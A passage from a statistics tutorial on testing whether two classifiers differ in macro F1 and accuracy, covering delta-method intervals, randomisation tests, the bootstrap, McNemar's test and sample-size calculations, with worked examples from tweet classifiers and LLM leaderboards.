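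*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) gives a similar example for tasks where an item can have several labels. Perfect predictions on a rare label raise macro F1 to 0.84, compared with only 0.59 for a common label. The paper also shows that a classifier with no useful information about a rare label maximises macro F1 by assigning that label to every item.

### Why counting wins does not work

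On a given test set, the split of the discordant items determines the gap in accuracy, but no such count determines the gap in macro F1. Models A and B from the first section show the problem. B alone is right on 51 tweets and A alone on 34, but this split is compatible with very different results on the 240 offensive and 620 inoffensive tweets:

| | Offensive tweets right | Inoffensive tweets right | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
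|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 528 | 80.0% | 0.755 |
| B, if it flags fewer tweets | 130 | 575 | 82.0% | 0.754 |
| B, if it finds more offensive tweets | 177 | 528 | 82.0% | 0.784 |

The paired binomial test gives a p-value of 0.08 for both versions of B. The first version has no advantage in macro F1, and the second is almost 3 points ahead. The test is still valid for accuracy, but equal accuracy and equal macro F1 are different null hypotheses.

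With three or more classes, macro F1 also depends on items that are not discordant. If both models mislabel an item but choose different wrong classes, each adds a false positive to a different class.

Binomial confidence intervals fail for the same reason. Anglin (2026) notes in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that F1 is not a binomial proportion, so the usual interval formulas for proportions do not apply to it. Recall in a single class is a proportion, however, and both models' recall is computed on the same items, so researchers who care mainly about one class can run the paired binomial test on the items of that class.

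### A large-sample interval for macro F1

Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derive an interval with the delta method, a standard way to approximate the variance of a non-linear function. They treat the test items as independent draws, each of which falls into one cell of the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes. In a large sample, the shares of items in the cells are approximately normally distributed around their true values, with known variances and covariances. Macro F1 is a smooth function of these shares, so it is approximately linear over a small range, and the variance of a linear function is easy to calculate.

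In terms of counts, their variance formula simplifies to

Var ≈ (1/*K*²) × [Σ F1_*k*(1 − F1_*k*)(2 − F1_*k*)/*D*_*k* + 2 Σ *n*_*ij* F1_*i* F1_*j*/(*D*_*i* *D*_*j*)],

where *n*_*ij* is the number of items of class *j* that the model labels *i*. The first sum runs over the classes and the second over all ordered pairs of different classes. The 95% interval is macro F1 ± 1.96 × √Var.

Their worked example has 100 items in three classes. The model gets 2 of 7 right in the first class, 70 of 74 in the second and 15 of 19 in the third. Macro F1 is 0.689 with an interval from 0.562 to 0.817, about twice as wide as the interval for accuracy, 0.804 to 0.936. The smallest class holds 7% of the items, but its term in the first sum makes up nearly three-quarters of the variance.

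For model A, the formula gives 0.755 ± 0.032. Comparing this interval with model B's would ignore the pairing, so we need a test on the difference in macro F1.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. Takahashi and colleagues apply it to a sleep-stage classifier tested on about 59,000 half-minute recordings and get an interval of ±0.4 points. But the recordings come from only 62 people, or about 950 each. By Anglin's rule of thumb for clustered data, a correlation of 0.01 between results for the same person would make the interval about three times as wide. The classifier's 3.3-point lead over the next best would probably still be significant, but a half-point lead would not.

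### How large is large enough?

Takahashi and colleagues checked their method on a million simulated test sets for each setting. The table shows coverage, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contain the true macro F1, for three classes of equal size and for classes with 80%, 10% and 10% of the items.

| Test items | Equal classes | Unequal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.1% | 79.0% |
| 50 | 93.5% | 86.4% |
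| 100 | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| 500 | 94.9% | 94.4% |

They conclude that the method works well on test sets of more than 100 items and that smaller sets are unlikely in practice. The second claim is less true now, since researchers often test language models on small, expensive sets of expert-written questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against such approximations for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the mean of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for each. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval for accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals extended above 100%, and others had zero width because a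 model had got every question right or every question wrong.

The delta method has the same weakness. If a model finds all five items of a rare class with no false positives, its F1 for that class is 1 and the class adds nothing to the estimated variance. Yet a model with a true recall of 70% would find all five about one time in six.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for the F1 score of a single class. They consider the delta method unreliable on small samples. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets from the observed items with replacement and recalculates the score, also gave intervals that contained the true value too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval that treats all confusion matrices as equally likely before seeing the data. Its intervals contained the true value about as often as intended at every sample size, but the simulation drew the true values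 from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average.

Anglin's simulations are a harder test because they fix the true precision and recall and make only 10% of the items positive. The ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items, and its coverage was often still below 95% with 100 to 300. Adding one imaginary item to each of the four cells before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost all conditions. The Bayesian method also amounts to adding one item per cell.

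Both sets of simulations cover the F1 of one class, and the remedy may not carry over to macro F1 with many classes. A task with 20 classes has 400 cells, 380 of them errors, so adding one imaginary item per cell would outnumber the real items in a small test set. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), macro-averaged scores always required more items than micro-averaged ones to reach the same coverage. The total number of items is therefore a poor guide to whether a large-sample interval for macro F1 is safe, and the size of the smallest class is a better one.

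## Randomisation tests on macro F1, step by step

A randomisation test estimates chance variation by randomly swapping the two models' predictions, so it needs no variance formula. If the models are interchangeable, it does not matter which of them produced which prediction. We can therefore measure how large a gap in macro F1 the swaps alone produce.

### The procedure

The test needs three labels for each item: the correct one, the old model's prediction and the new model's prediction.

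1. Compute macro F1 for both models and subtract. This is the observed difference.
2. Toss a fair coin for each item. On heads, swap the two models' predictions for that item. The correct label stays where it is.
3. Compute both macro F1 scores again and subtract.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000. Count the trials in which the difference, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as the observed one.
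5. Report *p* = (count + 1)/(trials + 1).

Ignoring the sign of the difference makes the test two-tailed. For every pattern of swaps, there is another that swaps only the items the first left unswapped, which reverses the sign. If we go through all patterns, the two-tailed p-value is therefore exactly twice the one-tailed one.

A randomisation test on macro F1 must swap the two models' predicted labels, rather than their right-or-wrong scores, and recompute the whole metric in a loop, because macro F1 is not an average of item scores. The paired permutation test in the Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) flips the sign of the difference between two models' scores on each item. With scores of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this tests accuracy.

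### A full enumeration

Suppose four of ten tweets are offensive. The old model flags one of these and nothing else. The new model flags all four, but also two inoffensive tweets. Macro F1 is 0.60 for the old model and 0.80 for the new one.

The models label five tweets differently. The new model is correct on three, all offensive, and the old model is correct on the other two, both inoffensive. Swapping identical labels changes nothing, so only swaps on these five tweets matter, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. The table lists 16 of them. The other 16 give the same differences in macro F1 with the opposite sign.

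| Offensive tweets the new model gets right (of 3) | Inoffensive tweets it gets right (of 2) | Arrangements | Difference in macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 (observed) |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.065 |

Seven of these 16 arrangements give a difference of at least 0.200, so the two-tailed p-value is 14/32, or 0.44. With a p-value this high, the 20-point lead on ten tweets is only weak evidence that the classifiers differ.

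With two classes, the exact test stays this simple for any test set. The difference depends only on how many discordant items of each class go to each model, and binomial coefficients give the number of arrangements for each split. If 51 discordant tweets are offensive and 34 are not, the full table has 52 × 35 = 1,820 rows, which a computer can add up instantly. With more classes, there are more combinations of labels, and the table soon becomes too large.

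*Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives a general algorithm for computing exact p-values. It builds up the distribution one item at a time and works for any metric that depends on sums of whole numbers over the items. When comparing the accuracy of part-of-speech taggers on 10,000 sentences, the algorithm takes about a tenth of a second, which is a tenth of the time needed for 20,000 random trials. But a difference in F1 for one class requires four running totals, and the computing time grows with at least the fourth power of the size of the test set, so random trials are the practical choice for macro F1 over several classes.

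### How many trials, and why add 1

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, tried every arrangement if the two systems differed on 20 responses or fewer, and otherwise ran 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 random trials. Fewer trials are usually enough. The standard error of an estimated p-value is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/trials). If the exact value is 0.05, a run of 1,000 trials could easily give anything from 0.036 to 0.064. With 10,000 trials the range shrinks to 0.046 to 0.054, and with a million the error is negligible. A researcher whose p-value is close to the threshold should run more trials, and should fix the number in advance to avoid stopping when the result happens to be favourable.

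The added 1 counts the observed arrangement among those the null hypothesis could have produced. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that without it, a difference that no trial reaches would get a p-value of zero. Leaving it out also gives slightly too many false positives. With 100 random trials, the observed difference is equally likely to take any of 101 ranks under the null hypothesis. Without the added 1, a researcher testing at the 5% level rejects when at most five trials reach the observed difference. This puts it in the top six ranks, which happens 5.9% of the time. With the added 1, the researcher rejects only when it is in the top five, or 5.0% of the time. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain why this correction keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of trials.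 With 10,000 trials, the correction hardly changes the result.

### With accuracy, it is the paired binomial test

If we run the same procedure on accuracy, swapping two correct predictions or two wrong ones leaves both scores unchanged. On a discordant item, a swap changes which model is correct, and the coin flip makes both outcomes equally likely. The number of discordant items that the new model gets right therefore has a binomial distribution with *b* + *c* trials and a probability of one half. The paired binomial test uses the same distribution. A randomisation trial adds to the count exactly when its split of the discordant items is at least as lopsided as the observed one, so if we go through all arrangements, the two tests give the same p-value.

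Random trials only approximate the exact p-value. For the 51 to 34 split between models A and B, the exact p-value is 0.082, and 10,000 trials would usually give something between 0.077 and 0.087. This error is unnecessary for accuracy because the binomial formula gives the exact p-value directly.

For macro F1, the same 85 discordant tweets can lead to very different p-values. The previous section described two versions of B, each right on 51 of these tweets, with A right on the other 34. The version that flags fewer tweets has almost the same macro F1 as A, and the randomisation test gives a p-value of about 0.9. The other version finds 17 more offensive tweets than A, and its macro F1 is almost 3 points higher. If this version alone is right on 34 offensive and 17 inoffensive tweets, and A alone is right on 17 of each, the test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

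### Errors that affect macro F1 but not accuracy

With three or more classes, two models can give the same item different wrong labels, and swapping these changes macro F1 but not accuracy.

Suppose two models are right on exactly the same items and differ only in how they mislabel 12 items from one large class. The old model puts these in a rare class, and the new model puts them in another large class. The rare class has 20 items, and each model labels 12 of them correctly. The F1 for the rare class is 24/(20 + 24) = 0.55 with the old model and 24/(20 + 12) = 0.75 with the new one. The 12 extra false positives barely affect the F1 of the other large class, which has hundreds of items.

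The two classifiers have equal accuracy and no discordant items, so the paired binomial test has nothing to count. In the randomisation test on macro F1, the 12 items have 4,096 arrangements. Only the observed arrangement and its mirror image give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/4,096, or 0.0005. The new model avoids a particular kind of error without being right more often. Whether this is useful depends on how much harm false alarms in the rare class cause.

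### From Fisher's teacups to Yeh

Ritzwoller and colleagues trace randomisation tests to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 described how to test a colleague's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In his test, she receives eight cups in random order, four with the milk poured first and four with the tea poured first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a taster who cannot tell the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

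The number of arrangements grows rapidly with sample size, so the method became practical only when computers became cheap. Yeh took the procedure from Noreen's 1989 textbook on computer-intensive tests. Chinchor, Hirschman and Lewis had already applied such tests to results from the third Message Understanding Conference (MUC), a competition in which programs extracted information from news reports.

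Yeh worried mainly that the usual tests treated the results of two systems as independent. To check this, Yeh compared programs that look for grammatical relations, such as subjects, objects and modifiers, in a test set containing 748 of them. Two programs of different design were trained on the same data, and the correlation between which relations each found had a median of 0.38 over ten subsets of the test set. In forty comparisons between variants of one program, all the correlations were positive and 37 were at least 0.5. If both results have the same standard deviation and a correlation of *r*, assuming independence overstates the standard deviation of their difference by a factor of 1/√(1 − *r*). This factor is 1.27 for a correlation of 0.38 and 2.24 for 0.8. A fine-tuned model and its predecessor are likely to be more like two variants of one program than two programs of different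 design.

For recall, the sign test (the paired binomial test) avoids this assumption. For precision and F1, Yeh used randomisation. The main example compares two methods of finding modifiers in a test set that contains 103 of them:

| | Both methods | Only method I | Only method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct relations | 19 | 28 | 6 |
| Spurious relations | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Method I reports far more relations than method II, so it has higher recall and lower precision. The methods differ on 28 + 6 + 43 + 9 = 86 responses. In each of 1,048,576 trials, Yeh randomly assigned each of these responses to method I or method II.

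| Metric | Method I | Method II | Trials at least as extreme | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45.6% | 24.3% | 96 | 0.00009 |
| F1 | 47.5% | 35.2% | 14,794 | 0.014 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 64.1% | 25,770 | 0.025 |

The recall figure is also a check on the random numbers. For a split of 28 to 6, the binomial formula gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.0001, which agrees with the 0.00009 from the trials.

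A chi-squared test that treats the two methods as independent does not detect the difference in precision. Its p-value is about 0.12, while Yeh puts the two-tailed randomisation test at just under 0.04. Yeh's figure is slightly puzzling because he gives 3% for the one-tailed version, which by the mirror-image argument should be exactly half the two-tailed value. Doubling the 0.025 in the table gives 0.049, which is only just significant at 0.05.

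Yeh left open the problem of related items, such as several comments by one author. Tossing a separate coin for each item wrongly treats related items as independent. A common remedy is to toss one coin per group of related items and swap either all of the group's predictions or none.

### The null hypothesis is stronger than equal macro F1

Fisher's calculation is justified because he put the cups in random order. Predictions are not randomly assigned to classifiers, so swapping them is valid only if they are exchangeable, which is the null hypothesis of the test. This means that, for items of any given class, the probability that A chooses label *i* and B chooses label *j* equals the probability that A chooses *j* and B chooses *i*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that permutation tests are tests of exchangeability whichever statistic is used. The statistic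 affects only which departures from exchangeability the test is likely to detect.

The distinction does not matter for accuracy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a paired permutation test on item scores assumes that the differences are symmetric around the true gap. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the difference on an item can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the average difference is zero, −1 and 1 are equally likely, so the differences are symmetric.

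Exchangeable models have the same confusion matrix in the population, and therefore the same macro F1, but models with the same macro F1 can have very different confusion matrices. Model A and the version of B that flags fewer tweets are clearly not exchangeable, because that version misses 30 more offensive tweets. A researcher who wants to know whether macro F1 differs needs the test to reject no more than 5% of the time when macro F1 is equal, even if the models are not exchangeable.

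Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, studied this problem for two independent samples, where each permutation moves observations between groups. If both groups have the same distribution, the false positive rate is exactly as intended. If only the quantity of interest is equal, permuting the data mixes two different distributions, and the mixture may vary more or less than the real data. In one of their simulations, two normal distributions had the same median but different spreads. With 401 observations from each, a one-tailed test on the medians at the 5% level rejected the null hypothesis 22% of the time, and larger samples did not fix the problem. Equal group sizes make a test on means safe, but not a test on medians.

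Two classifiers run on one test set differ from this setting because their results are paired. *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (2024) proves that, with two measurements per unit, the ordinary permutation test is valid in large samples if both measurements have the same distribution. By the same reasoning, the test should also be valid in large samples for two models with identical confusion matrices, even if their joint pattern of errors is not symmetric.

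The size of the distortion depends on how much the confusion matrices differ. For A and the version of B that flags fewer tweets, a large-sample calculation gives a false positive rate of just under 5%, so the distortion is harmless. It is larger for more extreme pairs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 items belong to a rare class. One model finds 20 of them and raises no false alarms. Another finds the same 20 and 75 more, with 350 false alarms. Both have a macro F1 of about 0.665. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points from one test set to another, but random swaps produce a standard deviation of only 2.4, so a test at the 5% level would reject about 12% of the time.

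The cautious model's F1 for the rare class depends on only 20 hits, so a few more or fewer change it a lot. Random swaps mix the two models' predictions into two sets with about 58 hits each, so their scores are more stable.

Chung and Romano solve this by studentising the statistic, which means dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error and recalculating both in every permutation. In their simulation with medians, this reduced the false positive rate from 22% to 5.3%. The test also remains exact if the two distributions are the same. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) recommend the same correction for comparing a classifier's performance on two groups of people, and warn that without it a test can also favour the wrong group. For paired data, *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) cites theory and simulations in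 support of a studentised permutation test on means.

None of these works covers macro F1 for two classifiers on the same items, but the correction is easy to apply there with the standard error in the next part. The ordinary test is good enough when the two models assign each class to similar shares of items. If one model uses a rare label several times as often as the other, the studentised version is safer.

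### The bootstrap and large-sample tests

The paired bootstrap resamples the test items with replacement, keeping both classifiers' predictions with each item, and recomputes the difference in macro F1 thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval for the difference, which the randomisation test does not provide. The results centre on the observed difference, not on zero, so they are not a null distribution. To get a p-value, the researcher shifts them to centre on zero, then counts how many are at least as large as the observed difference, ignoring the sign. Chandrahas's library includes a test of this kind for item scores.

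The bootstrap does not assume that the models are exchangeable, but it is only approximate. Small classes also cause problems, as the simulations in the previous section showed for single scores. A class with five items is missing from about 0.7% of the resampled test sets, and a class with two items from about 13%. When a class is missing, its F1 is either zero or undefined. Random swaps never change the correct labels, so every class keeps all its items.

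Takahashi and colleagues, whose interval for a single macro F1 appeared earlier, published a large-sample test for paired comparisons in 2023. It takes the covariance between the two models into account. A test of this kind is easy to compute item by item. For each model and each item, let

*g* = (1/*K*) × Σ [2*t*_*k* *p*_*k* − F1_*k*(*t*_*k* + *p*_*k*)]/*D*_*k*,

where the sum runs over the *K* classes, *t*_*k* is 1 if the item belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, *p*_*k* is 1 if the model predicts class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *D*_*k* is, as before, the class's items plus the model's predictions of it. This is roughly the item's effect on macro F1. The variance of the difference is then approximately Σ(*g*_B − *g*_A)², summed over all items, and dividing the observed difference by the square root of this gives a *z* value. For A and the version of B that finds more offensive tweets, *z*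 is 2.1 and the p-value is about 0.04, much as in the randomisation test. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.2 to 5.5 points.

*A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* (Hsu, Liu and Shyr, 2026) presents psF1, a method that calculates the distribution of F1 from binomial distributions of true and false positives. It also calculates the sample size a planned comparison needs. So far it covers only the F1 of one class in a binary task, and it assumes that the two classifiers' predictions are independent. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if one classifier is an improved version of the other, which can make the intervals inaccurate and lower the power. All 40 of Yeh's correlations were positive, which suggests that the assumption usually fails in such cases.

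The simulations by Hsu and colleagues also understate the power of the test by Takahashi and colleagues, because they set its covariance term to zero. Two classifiers' scores on a shared test set are correlated even if their errors are independent within each class, because both are scored on the same mix of positive and negative items. In one setting, with 250 items and F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720, psF1 detects the difference 87% of the time, a permutation test 85% and the Takahashi test 61%. Including the covariance raises the Takahashi test's expected power to about 85%.

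### An application to Reddit comments

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the randomisation test to compare nine models on 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims. The models classified each comment as spreading the claim, correcting it or doing neither. Each class has 300 comments. The fine-tuned model RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.62, and the best model without fine-tuning, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50.

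Lee and colleagues swapped the two models' labels comment by comment in 10,000 trials and used a two-tailed count. They set the smallest possible p-value to 1/10,000 instead of adding 1. They ran 17 comparisons and adjusted the p-values with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest by 17, the next by 16 and so on. RoBERTa's lead over Haiku has an adjusted p-value of 0.002, as do five other comparisons whose gaps range from 8 to 27 points. This is the lowest value the procedure can produce (17 × 0.0001 = 0.0017, which rounds to 0.002), so the evidence may not be equally strong in all six comparisons, and more trials might separate them.

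The test also does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that Llama-3-8B "matches" the much larger Llama-3-70B. The larger model leads by 4.4 points, with a p-value of 0.014 before adjustment and 0.128 after.

RoBERTa's 900 predictions also come from five checkpoints, because Lee and colleagues divided the comments into five parts, or folds, and trained a new checkpoint for each fold on the other four. The randomisation test treats the predictions as if one fixed classifier had made them all. The models without fine-tuning are the same in every fold, and their macro F1 has a standard deviation across folds of at most 0.04. RoBERTa's is 0.07, probably in part because some checkpoints turned out better than others. The test does not account for this difference between checkpoints, but a lead of 12 points would probably remain significant if it did.

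Lee and colleagues also compared the models' scores fold by fold with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs of the five differences and their ranks by size. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, so even if one model wins every fold, the exact two-tailed p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. No lead over five folds, however large, can therefore be significant at 0.05. RoBERTa beats Haiku in all five folds, and the result is still not significant, as Lee and colleagues point out. Ten folds would lower the minimum p-value to 2/1,024, but the training sets would overlap even more, and Dietterich's experiments showed that a t test on cross-validation folds gives too many false positives.

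## Which test detects more

The paired binomial test can detect only differences in accuracy, while the randomisation test on macro F1 can detect only differences in macro F1 or in the kinds of errors behind it. Their power can therefore differ greatly on the same predictions. A short formula gives the number of test items needed to compare accuracy. Working out that number for macro F1 requires more assumptions and usually a simulation.

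### How many items accuracy needs

Suppose each item scores 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old model is right, and 0 otherwise, so that the mean score is the observed gap in accuracy. Let *d* be the share of discordant items in the population and δ the true difference in accuracy. The squared score is 1 for discordant items and 0 for the rest, so its population mean is *d* and the variance of the scores is *d* − δ². With *n* items, the standard error of the observed gap is √((*d* − δ²)/*n*).

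A two-tailed test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around δ, and 80% of the time it is above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For a power of 80%, δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − δ²)/δ².

If the models are discordant on 10% of items and the true difference is 2 points, the number of items required for 80% power is 7.84 × 0.0996/0.0004, or about 1,950. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the number rises to about 2,600. The table shows the number of items for 80% power.

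| True difference | *d* = 5% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 |

Halving the difference in accuracy roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Halving the share of discordant items, those that only one model gets right, roughly halves that number. In Kotawala's data on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam-style questions, calme-3.1-78b leads CalmeRys-78B-Orpo by 1.7 points, and Reflection-70B leads Arcee-Blitz by 1.9. Detecting the gap takes about 780 questions for the first pair, which is discordant on 3% of questions, and about 5,800 for the second, which is discordant on 26%.

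The same formula gives the minimum detectable difference for an existing test set, approximately 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*). With 860 tweets and 10% discordant items, the minimum is 3.0 points. The team from the first section would need about 7,800 tweets to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point improvement.

Many power calculators assume independent samples, and adapting their output to paired data can go wrong. In Kotawala's example, the models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, their results have a correlation of 0.30, and the correct sample size is 1,028 items. A formula that counts the variance of only one model gives 736, and multiplying that by 1 − 0.30 gives 515. The R function `pwr.2p.test` counts the variance of both models and gives about 1,470, so the same multiplication leads to the right answer, although Kotawala lists it among the tools that return 736. Using *d* directly is safer.

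### Checking the formula by simulation

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the power of McNemar's test by simulation. They assumed that a new model is 2 points more accurate than the old one and that both are right or both wrong on 90% of items, so only the new model is right on 6% of items and only the old model on 4%. They drew many test sets with these probabilities, ran the test on each and counted the significant results. The power was about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000.

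The formula gives 29% and 81%. The small gap is probably due to the version of McNemar's test that Card and colleagues ran, since the exact test has power of about 24% and 79% in these two cases.

When power is low, significant results also tend to overstate the true difference. With 50 discordant items, the exact test requires a split of at least 33 to 17 for significance, which is a gap of 3.2 points on 500 items. The true difference here is 2 points, so every significant result with that many discordant items overstates it. In the simulation by Card and colleagues, significant gaps were on average 1.9 times the true difference with 500 items and 1.1 times with 2,000. If researchers publish mainly significant improvements from small test sets, many of those improvements will probably shrink on new data.

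A significant result can favour the worse model. This almost never happens when the true difference is 2 points. But if the difference is half a point and *d* is still 10%, a test on 500 items is significant only about 6% of the time, and about one in six of those significant results favours the worse model.

Card and colleagues say 500 items would be enough if the improvement were 4 points or if the models agreed on 97.5% of items. The formula gives about 480 items in both cases, because doubling the difference has the same effect as cutting the discordant items to a quarter.

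### Choosing a value for *d*

Researchers usually know what difference they hope to detect, but they rarely know *d* in advance. If they have both models' predictions on a development set (labelled data kept apart for tuning), they can estimate it from the number of discordant items there. Card and colleagues checked how well development data match test data using 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about short passages. For pairs of models, both the agreement rate and the difference in accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 between the development and test data.

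They then compared each submission with the best earlier one. On the development data, 19 of 143 submissions showed an improvement large enough for 80% power. Of these, 14 were significantly better on the test data, compared with only 3 of the other 124. This is good evidence for planning from development data, though a team that tunes its model heavily on the development set will overestimate the difference.

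Without the old model's predictions, a researcher can use past comparisons. From ten strong models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, Card and colleagues fitted the equation

agreement = 0.414 + 0.582 × (lower accuracy) − 0.466 × (difference in accuracy).

For an improvement of 2 points, the equation predicts that the two models will disagree on about 13% of test items if the old model's accuracy is 80%, and about 7% if it is 90%. The required test sets have about 2,500 and 1,400 items, respectively. The equation fits its data closely (R² = 0.97), but those data come from models from 2018 to 2020, most of them highly accurate. Two fine-tuned versions of one model may agree far more often than the equation predicts.

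Without an estimate of *d*, the accuracies still limit its possible values. With accuracies of 80% and 82%, *d* must be between 2% and 38%, so the required number of test items is between about 380 and 7,400. This range is wide enough to justify running a small pilot first to estimate *d*.

### The version of the paired test matters a little

Kotawala compared five paired tests on simulated data with 500 items: the uncorrected and corrected chi-squared forms of McNemar's test, the exact test, the mid-p test and a paired bootstrap. The accuracies ranged from 50% to 90%, with varying correlation between the models. In each setting, Kotawala chose the true difference for which the formula predicts a power of exactly 80%, and simulated 1,500 test sets. (The text describes nine combinations of accuracy and correlation, but the table of results covers five settings.)

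| Test | Median power | Largest departure from 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected chi-squared | 79% | 5.3 |
| Mid-p | 79% | 5.9 |
| Paired bootstrap | 79% | 5.2 |
| Exact | 76% | 10.2 |
| Corrected chi-squared | 76% | 10.6 |

All five tests had false positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%. The exact and corrected tests lost about 3 points of power in the median setting and more in the worst setting, which probably had few discordant items.

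A researcher who prefers the exact test can make up for its lower power with a slightly larger test set. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* gives the sizes needed for 80% power, averaged over 15 combinations of success rates and association. To detect a difference of 15 points, the mid-p test needs 104 pairs and the exact test needs 113. For 25 points, they need 43 and 49. By a rough calculation, the exact test needs 2/δ more items than the formula gives. For a difference of 2 points (δ = 0.02), that is about 100 items on top of 1,950.

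The randomisation test on accuracy is equivalent to the exact binomial test, so it is equally conservative. On macro F1 it is usually less conservative, because swaps in different classes change the score by different amounts. This creates more possible p-values, so the test can get closer to its intended false positive rate.

### Gaps that a leaderboard cannot resolve

Kotawala also applied the formula to public leaderboards, calculating how many items a test would need to detect the observed gap between each pair of models with 80% power. Kotawala calls a pair unresolved if the benchmark has fewer items than that. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, the borderline pair from the first section, are unresolved. Of the 10,042 questions, one model alone got 295 right and the other alone got 249 right, and a test would need 20,255 questions to detect a gap that small. The bootstrap interval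 for the gap also includes zero.

A pair of models is resolved if the gap between them is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a two-tailed p-value of about 0.005, so an unresolved pair can still differ significantly. The eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro split 787 to 684, with a p-value of 0.008, but they are unresolved because resolving them would take 13,086 questions and the benchmark has 12,032. As Kotawala acknowledges, the label adds no information to the p-value for any single pair. It is useful for planning, because it shows roughly how much larger a benchmark would have to be to resolve the pair.

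This is also why researchers should not treat power calculated from the observed gap as evidence about the models. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the true difference is. Card and colleagues advise against this practice and recommend choosing the difference of interest before the test.

The leaderboard comparisons used five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, which makes 40 pairs. Kotawala found 11 of them unresolved:

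| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| Over 5 points | 23 | 0 |

At one extreme, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B split 121 to 120 on the Winogrande task, and the required number is 2.4 million. Correcting for the 40 comparisons leaves 14 pairs unresolved instead of 11. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs are unresolved, or 5 if the test must allow for researchers continually checking the leaderboard as it grows.

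The number of unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs rises to 6 of 9 if the calculation treats the 14 subjects as clusters. The fourth model leads the fifth by 6.6 points, and a test would need only 433 questions to detect this if the questions were independent. But the lead comes mostly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raises the number to 13,621. Whether this correction is needed depends on the claim. If the 14 subjects stand for a much wider range, another selection could give a different gap, so the correction is necessary. If the claim is only about these 14 subjects in these proportions, the differences between them are not sampling error. Kotawala also tried grouping questions by difficulty, which left all nine pairs unresolved, but it is hard to see what wider population of difficulty levels those groups would represent.

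Kotawala checked the formula on real results by drawing 1,000 random samples of the size it prescribed for each of three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points. McNemar's test was significant in 80% to 83% of the samples, and in about 70% when they had a fifth fewer items. The check confirms the arithmetic, but it treats the observed gap as the true gap, which a researcher planning a new comparison doesn't know.

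### Two comparisons with opposite results

Neither the test on accuracy nor the test on macro F1 always detects more. The following example uses a test set of 2,000 items, 200 of them in a rare class, and three invented models (unrelated to the tweet classifiers A and B). A hit is a rare item that a model labels rare, and a false alarm is a common item that it labels rare.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | F1, rare class | F1, common class | Macro F1 |
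|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 92.0% | 0.500 | 0.957 | 0.728 |
| B | 120 | 80 | 92.0% | 0.600 | 0.956 | 0.778 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 93.0% | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.731 |

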